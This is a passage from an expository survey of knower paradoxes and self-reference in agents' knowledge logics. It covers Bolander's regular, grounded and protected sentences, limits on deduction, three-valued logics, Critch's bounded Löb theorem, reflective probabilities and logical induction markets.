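For example, suppose a designer keeps K as an operator but adds arithmetic, which supplies names for sentences, and the predicate "is true". An agent can then express "Bill knows everything that Sue knows" as "for every x, if Sue knows that x is true, then Bill knows that x is true". But the diagonal lemma also provides a sentence β provably equivalent to "I do not know that β is true". If the agent knows that "β is true" is equivalent to β, it can substitute one for the other, so β becomes a knower sentence and the paradox returns.

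### Regular sentences

In 1988, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque transferred the operator's levels to the predicate approach. They kept the full language but applied the reflection principles only to regular sentences. In Bolander's version of the definition, three rules generate these sentences:

- An atomic formula is regular if it does not contain K.
- If φ and ψ are regular, so are ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ and "for every x, φ".
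- If φ is regular, so is Kφ.

A regular sentence can apply K to the name of a particular regular sentence, but never to a variable. This excludes the knower sentence, which in full is "for every x, if x is the diagonalisation of α, then I do not know x". Des Rivières and Levesque proved that the four principles in Montague's theorem are consistent with the arithmetic of Q if they apply only to regular sentences. They proved the same for Thomason's five principles for belief. Their proof translates an operator logic into the language with the predicate.

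Bolander goes through eight sentences from his own examples to find out how much an agent can still do. The last two columns of the table concern wider classes that he introduced, the grounded and protected sentences.

| Sentence | Regular | Grounded | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows that the black block is on the floor | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent knows that it does not know that the striped block is on the white one | yes | yes | yes |
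| The agent knows that it does not know whether the striped block is on the floor | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent knows that it knows no sentence about the striped block | no | yes | yes |
| Ole knows that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows | no | yes | yes |
| John knows that Bill knows something that John does not | no | yes | yes |
| φ is common knowledge in a group | no | no | if φ is regular |
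| The agent never knows both a sentence and its negation | no | no | no |

The three regular sentences do not generalise over anyone's knowledge, and an operator could express them too. The other five, which do generalise in this way, were the reason for choosing a predicate.

Ole can still store his general sentence about Bill and Sue, but he cannot use it. If he learns that Sue knows when a certain jazz record came out, he cannot conclude that Bill knows it too. He would need closure to combine the two pieces of knowledge, and closure does not apply to the general sentence.

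### Morreau and Kraus's extension

Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus tried in 1998 to make general statements safe as well. Their language adds a kind of variable, X, for sentences, and a predicate P that is meant to be true of every sentence. A general statement must have the form "for every X, if P is true of X, then …" or "for some X, P is true of X and …". For example, "The system says only what it believes" becomes "for every X, if P is true of X, then if the system utters X, it believes that X is true". Morreau and Kraus proved that this wider class of sentences is safe for the same two sets of principles.

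Bolander objects that their theorem, as stated, adds almost nothing to the earlier one. Axioms are consistent if there is one model where they are all true, and none of these axioms requires P to be true of anything. In a model where P is true of nothing, every statement of the first form is trivially true and every one of the second form is false. The general statements then impose no conditions on what the agent knows, and des Rivières and Levesque's theorem already covers the rest.

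Morreau and Kraus's own model does not use this trick, and P has its intended meaning there. The objection therefore applies more to the wording of their theorem than to their construction. An axiom specifying which sentences P is true of would seem to answer it.

### Self-reference as a cycle in a graph

Bolander looked for a wider class by mapping which sentences depend on which. In his dependency graph, every sentence of the agent's language is a node, and arrows run

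- from ¬φ to φ, and from φ ∧ ψ to both φ and ψ;
- from "for every x, φ(x)" to each of its instances;
- from Kφ to φ.

A sentence is self-referential if a path of arrows leads from it back to itself. The knower sentence β has an arrow to its instance "if β is the diagonalisation of α, then I do not know β". A path leads from that instance to "I know β", which has an arrow back to β. "I know no sentence about the striped block" is on a similar cycle, because one of its instances is about the sentence itself.

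Every cycle includes an arrow from some Kφ to φ. All the other arrows lead to a sentence with fewer connectives and quantifiers, so a path made only of those arrows cannot return to its start. An arrow from Kφ to φ can lead to a much more complicated sentence, because Kφ contains only a number that names φ. Bolander also proves that every cycle passes through a sentence that applies K to a variable. It follows that no regular sentence is on a cycle, which is why regular sentences are safe.

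A cycle does not always produce a contradiction. "This sentence is true" and "this sentence is not true" have the same graph, a single arrow from the sentence to itself, but only the second is paradoxical. The graph shows what a sentence depends on, but not whether the dependence involves a negation. A designer who bans every cycle therefore excludes some harmless sentences.

To build a safe class, Bolander keeps the arrow from Kφ to φ only when φ is in the class. If the remaining graph has no infinite path, and therefore no cycle, he can assign truth values without conflict. He starts with the sentences that have no outgoing arrows, then assigns a value to each other sentence once all the sentences it depends on have one, giving Kφ the same value as φ. In the resulting model, the agent knows a safe sentence exactly when it is true, and all seven reflection principles hold for safe sentences.

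His first main theorem uses this method to show that the seven principles are consistent together for grounded sentences. A sentence is grounded if it does not itself apply K to a variable, although a sentence it names may do so. "Ole knows that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows" is grounded because the variable occurs only in the sentence that Ole knows, which the logic represents only as a number.

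The gain is smaller than it appears in the table. The sentence Ole knows is not grounded, so closure still does not apply to it and he still can't draw his conclusion about Bill. Similarly, a robot can now know "I know no sentence about the striped block" without contradiction, but only because it has no factivity principle that would let it conclude that the sentence is true.

### Limiting what a general claim covers

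One possible next step is to allow general claims as long as they are not negated. Bolander studied this idea for truth in *Restricted truth predicates in first-order logic*. Tarski's schema, "'φ' is true if and only if φ", is inconsistent with arithmetic if it applies to every sentence. Bolander claims, without including a proof, that any consistent theory that does not mention truth stays consistent when the schema is added, provided the schema covers only sentences that never apply "is true" to a variable inside a negation.

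The claim is too strong. Suppose an archive contains only the sentence "'Everything in the archive is true' is not true." Bolander's condition permits this sentence, because it negates a claim about a named sentence and contains no variable. It also permits "Everything in the archive is true", because that sentence does not negate "is true". The schema then leads to a contradiction, because everything in the archive is true if and only if the archived sentence holds, and that sentence holds if and only if not everything in the archive is true.

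Earlier results by Perlis and Solomon Feferman exclude the archived sentence because they do not allow any negated use of "is true". The same rule for knowledge would be useless to a robot because the robot could no longer reason about not knowing where a block is.

In his thesis, Bolander instead limits which sentences a general claim covers. A sentence is protected if it applies K to a variable only within claims of the form "for every x, if x is in S, then …", where S is a set of regular sentences that the agent's arithmetic can define. A sentence that contains such a claim is not regular, so the claim does not cover that sentence.

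The original graph still contains a cycle through the claim's instance about itself. But arithmetic proves that the claim is not in S, so the instance is true whatever the agent knows. Bolander therefore deletes the arrows from every sentence whose truth value he can settle without following a cycle. He proves that the remaining arrows form no infinite path through protected sentences. It follows that all seven principles are consistent for protected sentences, which is his second main theorem.

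Ole can now use what he knows if he words it as "for every regular sentence about cool jazz, if Sue knows it, then Bill knows it". Closure applies to this sentence, so when Ole learns that Sue knows the date of the record, he can conclude that Bill knows it. Agents can also reason about common knowledge of any regular sentence, such as "at least one child is muddy". An agent can consistently believe that it has no contradictory regular beliefs, and conclude from this that it does not believe both that the striped block is on the floor and that it is not. It cannot apply the principles to the broader claim that it has no contradictory beliefs at all.

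Bolander notes that the theorem fails if S may contain any grounded sentences. The archive example shows why, if we read K as "is true". The archived sentence only names another sentence, so it is grounded, and "Everything in the archive is true" would then count as protected.

Some safe classes are larger than the class of protected sentences, but there is no practical way to use a largest one. Bolander cites a proof by Vann McGee that no program can list the axioms that a largest safe class would give. A designer therefore has to choose a class large enough for the agent's task.

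### The striped block again

Bolander uses these tools to repair the robot's record of its ignorance, "I know no sentence about the striped block". He first limits the claim to sentences that do not contain "know", which removes the self-reference. The claim is still false, because the robot knows logical truths, including "the striped block is on the floor or it is not". He therefore limits it further, to atomic sentences without "know" and their negations, and the result is a protected sentence.

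The repair also needs to exclude identity statements. The robot's logic includes identity, so its knowledge of arithmetic, which includes logical truths, implies that it knows that the striped block is the striped block. This is an atomic sentence containing the block's name. If the robot stored the repaired sentence as something it knows, factivity would make that sentence true, and the robot would not know this identity, which is a contradiction.

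Bolander's theorem shows that the principles are consistent with one another and with arithmetic, but it does not rule out such accidents. A robot also stores claims about its own ignorance, and these may conflict with the principles. The model in his proof does not rule out a conflict either, because its agent knows every true protected sentence, including those about where the striped block is. A designer who wants a guarantee for an ignorant robot needs a separate proof that the robot's particular claims are consistent with the principles.

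### A machine that knows its own code

An agent can also reach the contradiction by knowing its own code. Suppose the agent is a program that lists everything it knows, and let e be its code. If the agent knows that e is its code, then for each sentence φ it knows that "I know φ" is equivalent to "program e lists φ". "Program e lists x" can be stated in arithmetic without K, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence β provably equivalent to "program e does not list β".

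Suppose the agent also knows that everything it knows is true, and that its knowledge has closure and includes arithmetic:

1. The agent knows that if e lists β, then it knows β. It also knows that in that case β is true, so e does not list β.
2. It therefore knows that e does not list β. By closure, it knows β.
3. Since e lists everything the agent knows, e lists β. So β is false, and the agent knows a falsehood.

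Such an agent therefore cannot know both what its exact code is and that its knowledge is all true. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a machine whose knowledge is all true can know this and also know that it is a machine, provided it does not know which one. In 2014, Samuel Alexander constructed a machine that knows its exact code but does not know that its knowledge is all true.

Neither an operator language nor a restriction to regular sentences prevents this contradiction. β is a plain sentence of arithmetic, so it is regular, and an operator language that includes arithmetic can express it too. Des Rivières and Levesque's theorem remains correct because it does not assume that the agent knows its own code. But a designer cannot rely on the theorem if the agent has an exact description of its own program. An agent that wants to approve a successor with its own axioms faces the same difficulty,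 because it knows which axioms the successor's proofs will use.

### Bolander's return to operators

By 2014, Bolander preferred operators to the approach of his thesis, for reasons he gave Luke Muehlhauser in *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*. Operator logics cannot express the paradoxical sentences, and reasoning in them often takes less computation, which is essential in practice. They also make it easier to model an agent with a limited depth of reasoning about knowledge.

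Bolander thought such limits matched what psychologists have found about people. False-belief tasks test whether a child can work out what someone with mistaken information will think or do. Children begin to master knowledge about knowledge at around four, and a further level at seven or eight. Even adults seldom go beyond three or four levels. An agent with a similar limit could not solve the muddy-children puzzle for a large group, but he thought it could still manage quite advanced social reasoning.

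His change of research topic also played a part. He had become interested in how an agent's knowledge changes when someone acts, and the logic that suited this work happened to use operators and no quantifiers. He told Muehlhauser that he still considered quantifying over beliefs interesting and important. He was also surprised that he accepted explicit levels for agents, since he preferred Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory to type theory, which avoids paradox by sorting objects into levels.

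The psychological evidence supports a limit on nesting, but not a ban on general claims. "Bill knows everything that Sue knows" has only one level of knowledge, so it should be no harder in that respect than "Bill knows that it is raining". People use such sentences all the time, for example when they say that a colleague knows more than they do about a subject. Protected sentences would suit such a speaker because they generalize only over regular sentences, whose depth a designer could also limit.

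The argument from computation is stronger, because predicate logic, unlike propositional operator logic, has no general procedure for deciding whether a sentence is a theorem. A planner that has to act soon may do better with propositional operator logic if its designer knows in advance what it will need to know about.

That condition often fails when an agent has to learn. Bolander told Muehlhauser that an agent needs introspection to recognise the shortcomings of its knowledge before it can deliberately improve that knowledge. A robot that meets an unfamiliar block can use a suitably protected predicate to record everything it doesn't know about the block in one sentence, and then ask for help. If it used a propositional operator logic instead, it could notice only the gaps its designer had provided for.

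## Restricting deduction instead of introspection

Montague, Thomason and Bolander all assume deductive closure, which no agent with limited time and memory has. Such agents might therefore seem to avoid the contradictions without giving up anything else, and a small example partly supports this. Suppose an agent knows every theorem of arithmetic, every sentence of the form Kφ → φ, and nothing else. Everything it knows is true. Kφ → φ could be false only if the agent knew φ and φ were false. Since theorems of arithmetic are true, φ would then be a shorter sentence of the same form, false for the same reason, and sentences cannot keep getting shorter forever. The agent therefore has factivity, self-trust and knowledge of arithmetic without contradiction, and the knower sentence β is a truth it does not know.

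Similar constructions work for Thomason's and Bolander's principles once closure is dropped. But such an agent never combines two pieces of knowledge, as a useful agent does. The question is how much deductive power an agent can have without the contradictions returning.

### Blaming closure for the paradox

Maitzen (1998), in *The Knower Paradox and Epistemic Closure*, argues that the paradox refutes even widely accepted closure principles. Avoiding the paradox by rejecting closure requires rejecting even very weak closure principles. Many philosophers doubt that people know whatever follows from many known premises together, because small risks of error add up. Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, points out that this doubt does not block the paradox, because the agent needs only one known premise, Kβ → β, and arithmetic supplies the rest of the proof of β. A single use of closure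 then gives the agent knowledge of β.

Some philosophers reject closure for reasons unrelated to the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* gives the example of tracking accounts, on which, roughly, someone knows a claim only if she would not believe it if it were false. A zoo visitor may then know that an animal is a zebra without knowing that it is not a painted mule, because a good enough painted mule would have fooled her. *Epistemic Closure and Epistemic Logic I* (Holliday 2014) explains that on some theories of this kind, an agent can fail to know a consequence even after competently deducing it.

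However, tracking does not explain why an agent should fail to know β. If β were false, the agent would know β, and by factivity β would be true. So β could not have been false, and there is no situation in which the agent would wrongly believe it. The philosopher Susan Haack required a solution to a paradox to give some reason for rejecting a principle besides the paradox itself. Maitzen's proposal would need a different argument to meet this requirement. *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria* (De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi, 2023) uses her requirements to judge other proposed solutions.

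Cross (2001), in *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure*, replied with a new version of the paradox. It replaces "the agent knows φ" with "φ follows from something the agent knows", written K⁺φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ that is provably equivalent to ¬K⁺γ. Suppose that K⁺γ → γ is true and that the agent knows it:

1. K⁺γ → γ implies γ. If K⁺γ held, γ would be true, and so K⁺γ would not hold. Therefore K⁺γ does not hold, which is what γ states.
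2. The agent knows K⁺γ → γ, so γ follows from something it knows. Therefore K⁺γ holds.
3. But K⁺γ → γ is true, so by step 1 K⁺γ does not hold.

The argument does not require the agent to know γ or any other consequence of its knowledge. K⁺ is close to implicit knowledge, so the paradox arises even for an agent that deduces nothing, provided it knows that whatever follows from its knowledge is true.

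According to Jerzak, Gabriel Uzquiano answered in 2004 that closure might be to blame after all. De Vos and colleagues say that the dispute concerns one of Cross's assumptions. The obvious one to question is that the agent knows K⁺γ → γ. This formula seems to follow from the factivity of knowledge, since valid inferences preserve truth, but someone who rejects closure can deny that the agent therefore knows it. Cross later corrected his argument by adding the assumption that derivability is transitive, meaning that if φ is derivable from ψ, and ψ from χ, then φ is derivable from χ. This is hard to dispute, so the correction hardly affects the disagreement.

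*Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox* (Poggiolesi 2008) concludes from Cross's result that closure cannot be the source of the paradox, and attributes it to self-trust instead. This goes too far, because the agent described at the start of this section satisfies Montague's other principles without closure, and K⁺γ → γ is true of it, though the agent does not know this. Cross's result shows that dropping closure does not avoid the paradox if the agent also knows that all consequences of its knowledge are true.

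Poggiolesi has a better reason for blaming self-trust. If we replace knowledge with provability in arithmetic, self-trust conflicts with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but closure does not. The strength of this analogy depends on what knowledge is. In *The Paradox of the Knower revisited*, Dean and Kurokawa (2014) contrast a "thin" notion of knowledge, separate from evidence and justification, with a "thick" one that resembles mathematical proof, and argue that the paradox concerns the thick notion. If an agent knows things by proving them, closure is easy to defend, because the agent can join two proofs into one. Self-trust would require a proof that all the agent's proofs are correct, which is much harder to obtain.

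### When a slow reasoner reaches the contradiction

An agent may lack closure only because it has not finished reasoning. Suppose a step-logic agent already has the four sentences it needs for Montague's derivation at tick 1, and applies modus ponens wherever it can at each later tick:

| Line in Montague's derivation | What the agent knows | Earliest tick |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | β → ¬Kβ | 1 |
| 5 | Kβ → β | 1 |
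| 6 | (Kβ → β) → ((β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ) | 1 |
| 9 | ¬Kβ → β | 1 |
| 7 | (β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ | 2 |
| 8 | ¬Kβ | 3 |
| 10 | β | 4 |

Lines 1 to 3 have no tick because they are an observer's conclusions about the agent. If the agent stops at tick 3, it knows that it does not know β, and it is right. If it continues to tick 4, it knows β, which makes β false.

The effect of the limit is clearer if K means "I know by tick n", so that β is equivalent to "I do not know β by tick n". If n is 3, the agent still infers β at tick 4, but β is now true because the agent did not know it by tick 3. If n is 4 or more, β is false because the agent knows it by tick n. Modus ponens does not lead from truths to a falsehood, so one of the agent's starting sentences must then be false. The others are theorems, so the false one is line 5, "if I know β by tick n, then β". The agent can therefore trust what it concludes about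 β by tick 3, but not by tick 4.

The safe limit also depends on what the agent starts with. Arithmetic proves (Kβ → β) → β, and an agent that has this theorem at tick 1 reaches β at tick 2. An agent that has to prove the theorems from the axioms of arithmetic takes much longer. A limit also blocks harmless reasoning that takes too many ticks. With a limit of three ticks, the agent can infer r in the chain example but can't complete a chain with one more link.

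### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Andrew Critch proved in 2016 that limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates. Let □ₙφ mean that φ has a proof of at most n characters. For a fixed n, a system can prove □ₙφ → φ without assuming its own soundness, by checking every string of up to n characters. If one of them proves φ, then φ is a theorem. If none does, □ₙφ is false and the conditional holds trivially. But a proof that checks the strings one at a time is far longer than n characters.

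Critch's theorem concerns a claim p(k) about a number k, with a limit f(k) on proof length that grows with k:

If a system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) holds for all large enough k, then it also proves that p(k) holds for all large enough k.

The system must be able to express claims about its own proofs and form self-referential sentences about them. It must also be able to combine two proofs, and to prove that a short proof exists, without making the result too long. These two abilities correspond to closure and positive introspection, respectively. The function f must be computable and increasing, and must grow fast enough compared with the number of digits in k. How fast depends on how much longer it takes to prove that a proof exists than to write the proof down.

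Critch applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two copies of a program play, and each cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate. Let p(k) be the statement that both copies cooperate. If p(k) has a short enough proof, both copies find it and cooperate, so □ₖ p(k) → p(k) follows from the program's code. By the theorem, the copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. Ahrenbach cites earlier work on cooperation between agents that obey Löb's theorem.

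The same reasoning limits an agent that wants to approve a successor. Suppose the agent can prove that, for all large k, a given action is safe in situation k if the successor can prove it safe within f(k) characters. Under Critch's conditions, the agent can then prove that the action is safe in every situation with large enough k. So it can't use this general trust in the successor's proofs to approve only the actions that the successor has good reason to take.

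### Withdrawing both sides of a contradiction

An agent can also allow contradictions and deal with them afterwards. An agent whose beliefs change will produce some contradictions even if its principles are sound. In an example from *Languages with Self Reference II*, an agent has exactly two beliefs and notices this. If it then believes "I have exactly two beliefs", it has three, so the new belief is false.

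In active logic, the later name for step logic, an agent that finds φ and ¬φ together records a direct contradiction at the next time step and stops carrying either sentence forward. In classical logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction, but an agent needs particular rules and further steps to derive an arbitrary one. An agent that lacks those rules, or withdraws the pair before completing those steps, can continue to reason about other things.

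Suppose an agent that can report what it believes has an outdated "I do not know r" in memory when it infers r. At the next tick it adds "I know r", and at the tick after that it withdraws both reports. Because r is still in memory, the agent immediately concludes again that it knows r, and nothing gives it a reason to restore the outdated report. Withdrawing both reports therefore corrects the mistake without a rule for choosing between them.

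Withdrawing both contradictory beliefs does not work for β. The agent in Montague's derivation has ¬Kβ at tick 3 and β at tick 4. At tick 5, introspection on β gives it Kβ, which contradicts ¬Kβ. If it withdraws both at tick 6, lines 4 and 7 are still in memory and give ¬Kβ again, while β gives Kβ again. The contradiction returns at once and keeps returning until the agent gives up a premise, such as line 5. To find that premise, the agent would need a record of how it reached each conclusion.

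The rule has two other gaps. An agent that holds p, "p implies q" and "not q" has inconsistent beliefs, but does not notice this until it infers q. And when an agent withdraws a sentence, it keeps the conclusions it has already drawn from that sentence and may act on them.

### Changing what counts as a valid inference

The remaining proposals weaken the logic itself or the rules that connect sentences to truth and knowledge. Perlis kept classical logic in 1985 but changed the principle for truth to

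"φ" is true if and only if φ*,

where φ* is the result of replacing "ψ is not true" in φ by "the negation of ψ is true", once negations apply only to the simplest parts of φ. Sentences about blocks stay the same. The liar sentence λ, which states that λ is not true, now leads only to the conclusion that λ is true if and only if its negation is. This holds without contradiction if neither is true.

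*Languages with Self Reference II* mentions the traditional definition of knowledge as true belief. With Perlis's principle for truth, that definition also makes β harmless. The agent can believe β, and what β states can be the case, but the agent does not know β if neither β nor its negation counts as true. However, the agent may no longer infer from a sentence that the sentence is true, even for some logical truths. For example, "λ is true or λ is not true" is a theorem of classical logic, but it does not count as true under Perlis's principle.

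Jerzak changes the logic directly. He argues that the knower and liar paradoxes have the same structure and therefore need the same solution. In his logic, every sentence has the value 0, ½ or 1. The value of ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ, a conjunction has the lower value of its two parts, and a disjunction has the higher. An inference is valid if the conclusion has value 1 whenever the premises do. In his construction, β and ¬β both have the value ½.

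The classical proof supposes Kβ, derives a contradiction, and concludes ¬Kβ. In Jerzak's logic, K3, a sentence can lead to a contradiction because it has the value ½, in which case its negation also has the value ½. Reductio, the rule that allows the final step, is therefore invalid in K3. The rule for proving "if φ then ψ" by supposing φ and deriving ψ is also invalid. If "φ implies ψ" abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ, even "φ implies φ" fails when φ has the value ½. Jerzak therefore adds a separate conditional devised by Hartry Field, and proves that factivity, self-trust and closure under the weaker logic then hold together for every sentence.

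He is less confident about this solution for mathematical knowledge. An agent that refers to sentences by code numbers may not recognise which sentence a number names, so he doubts that it must know factivity in the form the paradox requires. This doubt is less convincing for a program that assigned the numbers itself.

Weakening the logic does not model limited deduction, however, because the agent is still logically omniscient with respect to the weaker logic. Modus ponens is valid in K3, so Jerzak's agent knows r at once in the chain example, no matter how long the chain is.

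Graham Priest's logic of paradox, LP, uses the same three values but also accepts conclusions with the value ½, so β counts as both true and false. De Vos and colleagues describe this as a solution in which the paradoxical conclusion remains but is no longer unacceptable. LP keeps all the logical truths of classical propositional logic, but a contradiction no longer implies everything. Like Levesque's situations, LP also gives up modus ponens when "implies" abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ, so the agent in the chain example cannot infer even q.

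Priest and others add stronger conditionals to restore modus ponens, but Löb's theorem limits how strong these can be. The theorem's proof uses no negation, so an agent can't avoid it just by tolerating contradictions. If the agent trusts all its beliefs and its conditional obeys the usual rules, the agent will conclude that every sentence is true.

### What each restriction costs

Three inferences make the costs easier to compare. The first is the inference to r in the chain example. In the second, Ole infers that Bill knows the date of the jazz record because Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows. In the third, an agent infers that it does not know some plain fact because knowing it would lead to a contradiction.

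| Approach | r in the chain example | Bill knows the date | Ignorance shown by contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Limit on steps | if within the limit | if within the limit | if within the limit |
| Withdrawing contradictions | yes, while the premises remain | yes, while the premises remain | yes, while the premises remain |
| K3 | yes | yes | only with an extra assumption |
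| LP, with "implies" as ¬φ ∨ ψ | no | no | not in general |
| Principles for regular sentences only | yes | no | yes |
| Principles for protected sentences only | yes | if the claim covers only regular sentences | yes |

The extra assumption in K3 is that the agent either knows the fact or does not. This is automatic in classical logic, and a designer can add it to K3 for any sentence whose value must be 0 or 1. All regular sentences qualify, because working out the value of a regular sentence never leads back to that sentence. But a designer who adds the assumption for regular sentences has to sort sentences much as des Rivières and Levesque did. The benefit of this extra work is that factivity and self-trust also hold for sentences that are not regular.

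Haack also required that a solution not be so broad that it cripples reasoning we want to keep. By that standard, giving up closure everywhere is a poor choice for a robot that needs closure mostly for sentences about blocks. Using protected sentences preserves more of the robot's ordinary reasoning than any of the restrictions on deduction, except when its task needs unprotected general claims about knowledge.

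Neither K3 nor a restriction to regular sentences helps with a machine that knows its own code. The paradoxical sentence belongs to plain arithmetic, where every sentence has the value 0 or 1, so classical reasoning remains valid for it. Giving up closure blocks the argument, because the machine has to combine several things it knows to reach the sentence. A limit on steps also blocks it, but only if the machine stops in time.

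## Assigning probabilities to unproved logical claims

Most of the models so far treat belief as all or nothing. The agent in the chain example, for instance, either has inferred r or has not. But people usually have degrees of confidence about questions they have not settled. Someone about to test whether 8051 is prime may know that roughly one number in nine of that size is prime, and so start with a probability of about 11%. If she divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 without success, her probability should rise to nearly 50%, because every larger prime passes these four tests but fewer than a quarter of all numbers do. This change comes from calculation alone, without any new observation of the world.

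*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of an agent that knows a computer's program but is unsure of the output. The uncertainty is empirical if the input depends on a coin toss that the agent did not see. It is logical if the agent knows the input but has not worked out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Ordinary probability theory handles only empirical uncertainty.

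### Why coherent probabilities require omniscience

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the standard axioms. Under these axioms, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. So if φ implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ. In the chain example, an agent with coherent probabilities that is certain of the three premises must be certain of r at once. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the rules of arithmetic imply this, so an agent that is certain of those rules must also be certain of the digit.

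The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who violates them will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose money. Suppose an agent gives a 10% probability to the digit being 7 and therefore sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is. If the digit is 7, the agent is bound to lose 90 cents, but a bookmaker has to know the digit to exploit this. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent does not. The argument therefore shows that an agent can lose money through ignorance when a better-informed person offers bets, which is equally true of ignorance about empirical facts, such as which horse will win a race.

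In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reissued 2012), Ian Hacking pointed out that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He proposed relaxing the axioms to depend on what a person knows. She must be certain of a logical truth only if she knows that it is one, and she need not know everything that follows by modus ponens from what she knows. The agent in the chain example may then give r a probability of 50% until it infers r. Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal also limits the axioms to a finite stock of sentences. The agent's probabilities have to respect only the implications among those sentences that it can establish with its limited resources.

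Both proposals permit unreasonable uncertainty as well as reasonable uncertainty. Hacking's rule allows an agent that cannot compute a remote digit of π to be 99% sure that the digit is a 9. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the axioms until the agent finds a proof does not determine what its probabilities should be before then.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no program can calculate fully coherent probabilities for a language that includes arithmetic. If every arithmetical truth must have probability 1, the probabilities are not even definable in arithmetic, because a definition would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. The most natural weaker requirement, based on provability, allows definable probabilities, but no program can compute them.

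A computable agent can approach coherence but never fully reach it. Suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities that give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1. It could then go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, accepting either the sentence or its negation and always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted above zero. At least one of the two choices would always work, and the program could find it by calculating precisely enough. The program would thus answer every arithmetical question without contradicting the axioms, which Barkley Rosser's form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

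### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

Degrees of belief also change what an agent can know about itself. Suppose its language has a symbol P for its own probabilities, and the diagonal lemma provides a sentence H that is provably equivalent to "P(H) is below ½". If the agent always knew its exact probabilities, it could not give H any probability at all:

- If P(H) is below ½, the agent is certain that it is, and therefore certain of H. So P(H) is 1.
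- If P(H) is ½ or more, the agent is certain that it is, and therefore certain that H is false. So P(H) is 0.

This is Bolander's contradiction about perfect introspection, in numerical form. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around it, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organisation in Berkeley.) They required the agent to know its probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small error:

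If a < P(φ) < b, then the agent is certain that a < P(φ) < b, for all rational numbers a and b.

Now the agent can set P(H) to exactly ½. It is certain that P(H) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.499 and 0.501, but it cannot determine from any such interval whether P(H) is below ½. It can therefore assign probability ½ to the claim that P(H) is below ½, which is H itself. The four researchers proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities meets this condition for every sentence of the language at once.

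The result gives the agent something close to a truth predicate. When the agent gives a sentence probability 1, it is certain that this probability is above 0.99 and every other fraction below 1. The predicate falls short only for sentences such as G, which states that P(G) is below 1. The agent has to give G probability 1, so it is wrongly certain that P(G) is below 1, though the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

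*How to express self-referential probability* instead adapts Saul Kripke's construction for truth. Its theory need not determine the probability of every sentence. For some sentences, it may establish only that the probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive.

Christiano and his colleagues solved the problem of self-reference, but only for a logically omniscient agent. The agent's probabilities are coherent, so no program can compute them, and the proof shows only that they exist.

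### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues looked for probabilities that a program can compute and improve over time. They treat an agent's probability for a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. An agent that gives a sentence a probability of 10% will buy or sell shares in it at 10 cents each. The agent sets new prices every day.

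The first is deduction, in which a theorem prover adds finitely many sentences to a public list each day. On day n, for instance, the list could contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

The second is trading. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. It must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't switch it from buying to selling.

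To value shares in unsettled sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues use every world that obeys propositional logic and makes the listed theorems true. Many of these worlds are mathematically impossible. A world where 8051 is prime remains until deduction rules it out. The criterion then has two parts:

A trader exploits the market if and only if the value of its holdings, across all days and all worlds not yet ruled out on each day, is bounded below but not above.

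A market is a logical inductor if and only if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Before the theorem appears on the list, the trader could lose 50 cents on each share. Afterwards, every share is worth $1 in all remaining worlds, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, which means this market is not a logical inductor.

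Traders can also profit from sentences that no one will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ is provable. A trader that buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents pays $5. Once the theorem is on the list, at least one of them is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that this valuation makes the system more than a market in provability. If shares paid out only on proof, an unprovable sentence and its unprovable negation would both be worthless. In a logical inductor, both can keep prices above zero, and the two prices still add up to $1.

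It is not obvious that a program can produce such prices, because the prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one in three stages:

1. The program lists all polynomial-time traders and takes one more of them into account each day. It limits each trader to a budget by scaling down any order that could lose more.
2. It combines the traders, at every possible budget, into one large trader. The weights shrink fast enough to keep the total risk finite.
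3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Because all the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

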